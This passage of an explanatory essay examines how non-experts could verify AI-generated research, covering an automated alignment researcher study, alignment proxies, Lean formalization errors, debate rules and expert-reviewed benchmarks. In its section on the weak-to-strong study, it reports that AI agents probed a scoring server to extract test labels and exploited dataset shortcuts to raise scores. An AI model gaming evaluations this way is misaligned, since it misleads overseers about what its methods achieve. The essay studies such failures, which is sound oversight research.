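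In this comparison, the two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and ask for a score as often as they liked. The study doesn't show how well two people would have done with the same freedom.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, changing the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

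Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had reached a PGR of 0.78, while another method had reached 0.97. So the study doesn't show how the higher-scoring method would have done in production.

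### What a non-expert could have confirmed

Most of the study's factual claims would suit factored evaluation.

| Claim | What a non-expert could check |
|---|---|
| The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97, and the researchers' best had 0.23 | The server's records of both scores |
| The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code | The results files for the two transfer tests |
| The agents did not extract the test labels from the server | The log of submissions, with an explanation of what to look for |

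The last check would have found that some agents changed their answer to only one test example between submissions, then compared the scores to learn which answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. A careful reader who knew of this trick could spot such pairs of submissions in a log.

Other tricks are harder to classify as cheating. On the maths task, an agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it had the strong model always choose that answer. On the coding task, agents grouped the solutions by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups had more errors, much like the style shortcut in the method M example. Blocking access to the test data, as the later automated laboratory does, would stop agents from extracting labels but not from finding these patterns.

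Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, even though they had worked hard to remove patterns that agents could exploit. In maths and coding, methods that relied on such patterns also passed the tests on harder problems that were meant to catch them. A non-expert who asked whether a method worked on different data would have been told, correctly, that it did. Anthropic says that the team detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't invalidate the main result.

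Confirming all of this would still have left open the main question of whether a method that raises PGR between these two small models helps people supervise a system smarter than they are. The answer depends on how well the experiment's substitutes match what they replace. A half-billion-parameter model stands in for people, although it probably makes different mistakes. A four-billion-parameter model stands in for a superhuman one, and predicting preferences between chatbot replies stands in for judging advanced work. PGR also requires correct labels, which nobody would have for work that people cannot judge.

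### Why the method did not transfer

The method that Wen and colleagues tried in production uses the strong model's preferences between replies, taken before any training, to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong. It then corrects those labels and trains on the result. This can work only if the initial preferences contain useful information. On the production data, they were too weak to correct many labels.

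Wen and colleagues suspect that this was their own "elicitation failure" rather than a fundamental limit, because they asked the model for a one-token choice between A and B and did not try letting it reason first. Their more general explanation is that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular data and models they were developed on. The failure on code fits this explanation, because the second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code than for maths.

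Both explanations are plausible, and one trial of one method is not enough to decide between them. A non-expert could have confirmed that the gain was within the noise, but would have had little basis for predicting that it would be. An expert who knew how the method worked could at least have asked beforehand how strong the model's initial preferences were on the new data. That question could then have become an ordinary step, answered by a measurement.

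### Measuring alignment through proxies

The researchers in the production trial had data on what people preferred, so they could see that the method had failed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, usually lacks such a test. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, measure it on a benchmark and try again, but nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm to see what it does.

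Alignment researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on specially trained models, and signals from inside a model. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer from the results about the system a company wants to release. Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgment one of the most important tasks in a safety assessment and one that people do badly.

Training an AI system to make these judgements runs into the same difficulty. Suppose researchers want an agent that can design experiments to test whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that this skill carries over. But if those tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may learn the wrong thing. To find out, the researchers would have to make the judgement they were trying to automate.

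Science has often recovered from bad framing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects such errors where tests are easy. But in alignment, an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

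This makes the fifth premise much weaker for alignment research than for most machine learning. A laboratory that tries a method for judging maths solutions and finds it useless in practice loses time and money, but it learns from the trial. There may be no such trial to show that a safety test measures the wrong thing, so confirming every step of a safety paper might settle only a small part of the uncertainty.

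The problem could get worse as agents take over more of the research. People invented PGR, and the agents in the weak-to-strong study only tried to raise it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to propose their own metrics, with flaws that are harder to spot. Every later study that optimised such a metric would inherit its flaws.

### When a computer checks every step

Formal mathematics is the best case for checking steps. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its language, so humans don't need to judge individual steps and small errors don't build up. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant.

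*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the difference can be with three Lean versions of the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One version is right. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. The theorem says that the function's value at some point is at least as high as at all the others, but the third version says only that for every point there is one where the value is at least as high. This is trivially true because each point satisfies the condition for itself.

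A careful non-expert could probably tell those last two sentences apart. The missing condition is harder to notice. Few non-experts can read Lean, so they would need someone to translate the formal statement back into words, and that translation can also be wrong.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs. An AI agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote Lean versions of 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 198 as well-formed, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of these, or 27%, differed in meaning from the textbook originals.

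Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same statements, and an automatic grader rejected a combined 54 of their well-formed translations. Two AI models reviewed those 54 more closely and classed only four as translation errors, though one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 itself. Mistranslations of textbook statements may soon be rare, but people may still disagree about what counts as a faithful translation. In one of the human audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

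Translations of whole texts have been less reliable. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a Meta project that used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean expert who looked at it could not find a translated statement without a fatal error.

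Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with the Lean version. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem, but some intermediate results differ. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean result requires five. Another bound has a different form and a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues say only that Lean has not checked the written proof, not that it is wrong. These differences matter a lot to a reader who wants to reuse the paper's lemmas, but little to one who wants to know whether the theorem is true.

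They also prove that no algorithm can always translate mathematical text faithfully. One of their examples defines a number as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest element returns 0 when there is none, so Lean can accept a proof about a number that doesn't exist. Deciding in general whether such definitions refer to anything is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still check statements one at a time.

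### Choosing between two readings

Sometimes an author's wording fits more than one formal statement. Eigner and colleagues tested their checking tools on the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of at least zero, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is meant as a rounded figure and false if it is meant as an exact one.

Their software detected the ambiguity before the checks ran and split the claim in two. Lean and the Wolfram Language both refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both. The author must then say which reading they meant, and Eigner and colleagues write that "No tool can make this choice." They also freeze the list of claims before the checks begin, so that nobody can replace a claim with an easier one. These rules are sensible, but Eigner and colleagues have tried them on only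 two short claims and have not measured how often the rules catch a misreading.

The choice about 0.37 requires knowing what the author wanted, but little mathematical skill. The same is true of some framing choices in machine learning. A non-expert who commissioned the work on method M may know that they want to check research proofs rather than school exercises, but they probably don't know whether a model that does better on one will do better on the other.

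Even a faithful translation can settle the wrong version of a question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was published with vague wording. In January 2026 an AI system produced a Lean proof of one version, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that one. Participants in an online forum identified the intended version, and further AI work extended the argument to it. Lean could confirm the first proof, but people who knew the subject had to work out which problem Erdős meant.

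### Writing the framing down as a claim

One reply is that a framing choice can be stated as a claim and checked like any other. In the running example, someone could add the subclaim "models that score higher on this test are also better at checking research proofs". The evidence might be the scores of ten existing models on both the test and a small set of proofs that experts have marked. A non-expert could check whether the two sets of scores rank the models similarly.

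This is an improvement because it makes the assumption visible. It also replaces a judgment of relevance, which lay readers make poorly, with something closer to matching. But an expert has to mark the proofs, and the relationship may not hold for M. If an AI system searched hundreds of methods for one that raised the test score, it may have found a shortcut that the ten existing models did not use. The evidence would have to include the model trained with M.

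AI critics could suggest some of these claims. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 good research proposals so that the experiments clearly did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The same model missed many subtler weaknesses in real proposals, so a critic may catch a plainly irrelevant test but miss a plausible one that rewards style.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues have agents argue about the framing before the work begins. One agent argues for questions that matter to practitioners, another for rigorous and novel theory, and a third for the paper's overall story. The researchers say this gave better research plans than a single agent did, but they present it as an observation from building the system, not a measured result. A non-expert could follow such an argument but would still need some idea of which objections usually matter to choose the winner.

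### A question about misleading implications

Debate has a rule for arguments that create a false impression using only true claims. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, each debater supported an answer with smaller questions and answers, and the debate then moved to one of these. A dishonest debater could choose only true answers that together suggested something false, which left the honest debater with no false answer to attack.

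Barnes and Christiano's solution was to add another question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can choose this question and explain why the true answers do not support the conclusion.

Suppose the debate is about whether the laboratory should use M to check research proofs. One side says yes and cites the score of 71.5, the baseline of 70.0 and the lack of overlap with the training data. The other side accepts all three facts and chooses the extra question. It can argue that the test contains only school exercises, or that N scores 74.0. This resembles the root step in factored evaluation, except that an opponent can bring in facts the claim tree left out.

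The rule helps only if the top question is broad enough. If the debate is about whether M raises the score on this test, the three answers do support "yes", and objections about research proofs are irrelevant. Whoever sets the top question must therefore start with the decision the laboratory faces rather than the paper's claim. A non-expert could often do this, because it requires knowing the purpose of the work more than knowing the field.

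The judge's task may still be hard. When the debaters disagree about whether school exercises predict performance on proofs, the judge must still assess relevance, as in a whole-paper review. The opponent can split that question into smaller ones and cite evidence, which should help when there is a known counterexample. It helps less when the opponent's doubt comes from experience that they can't break into checkable steps. Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how much the extra question improves judges' accuracy.

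For their physics problems, they also let debaters ask a "question-definer" what an ambiguous question meant. This person did not see the debate and needed no more knowledge of physics than the judge, but could read similar problems to learn the usual assumptions. A new research question has no similar problems to consult, so the person who commissioned the work would probably have to take this role.

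### Letting experts fix the question in advance

Experts could instead settle the framing before the work starts and leave the rest to non-experts or software. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project from Google DeepMind and others, shows that this can work well. It is a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures, and people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution.

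When AI systems later produced major results, reviewers did not need to trust a system's own statement of the problem it claimed to have solved. Mathematicians confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem also uses the collection's statement, changing only notation and other technical details.

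OpenAI's result concerns fluids with an external force acting on them, and it establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. Someone who heard only that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down might assume that this happens without any force. The theorem does not support that conclusion, even though the root claim is true and the expert framing is right.

The project has fixed 291 Lean statements that did not express the intended meaning. In some, the original text was clear and the Lean version was wrong. In others, the text left out a detail that mathematicians take for granted, or was mistaken. The last kind is the hardest to fix for a Lean expert who does not know the field. Erdős Problem 978, for example, needed several extra conditions to make sense.

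AI systems helped find these errors by trying to prove and disprove the statements. An unexpectedly easy proof often means the statement is wrong. The collection also includes 2,144 simple test statements that check whether the definitions work as intended. Machine learning researchers could do something similar by trying to score well on a new benchmark without the skill it is meant to measure. If a model can get 75% on the maths test from writing style alone, the test needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare M with the baseline.

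Fixing the question in advance still requires experts, but it could save a lot of expert time, because a few experts can check one statement or benchmark and many non-experts can then check the papers that use it. This works best in mathematics, where a correct statement stays correct however hard an AI system tries to prove it. A benchmark can become less informative as systems find ways to raise the score. In the weak-to-strong study, experts designed the tests with care, but the agents still found shortcuts that none of the experts had expected. Experts would therefore have to recheck a benchmark after AI systems had optimised against it, ideally by trying the winning methods on tasks that the systems had never seen.
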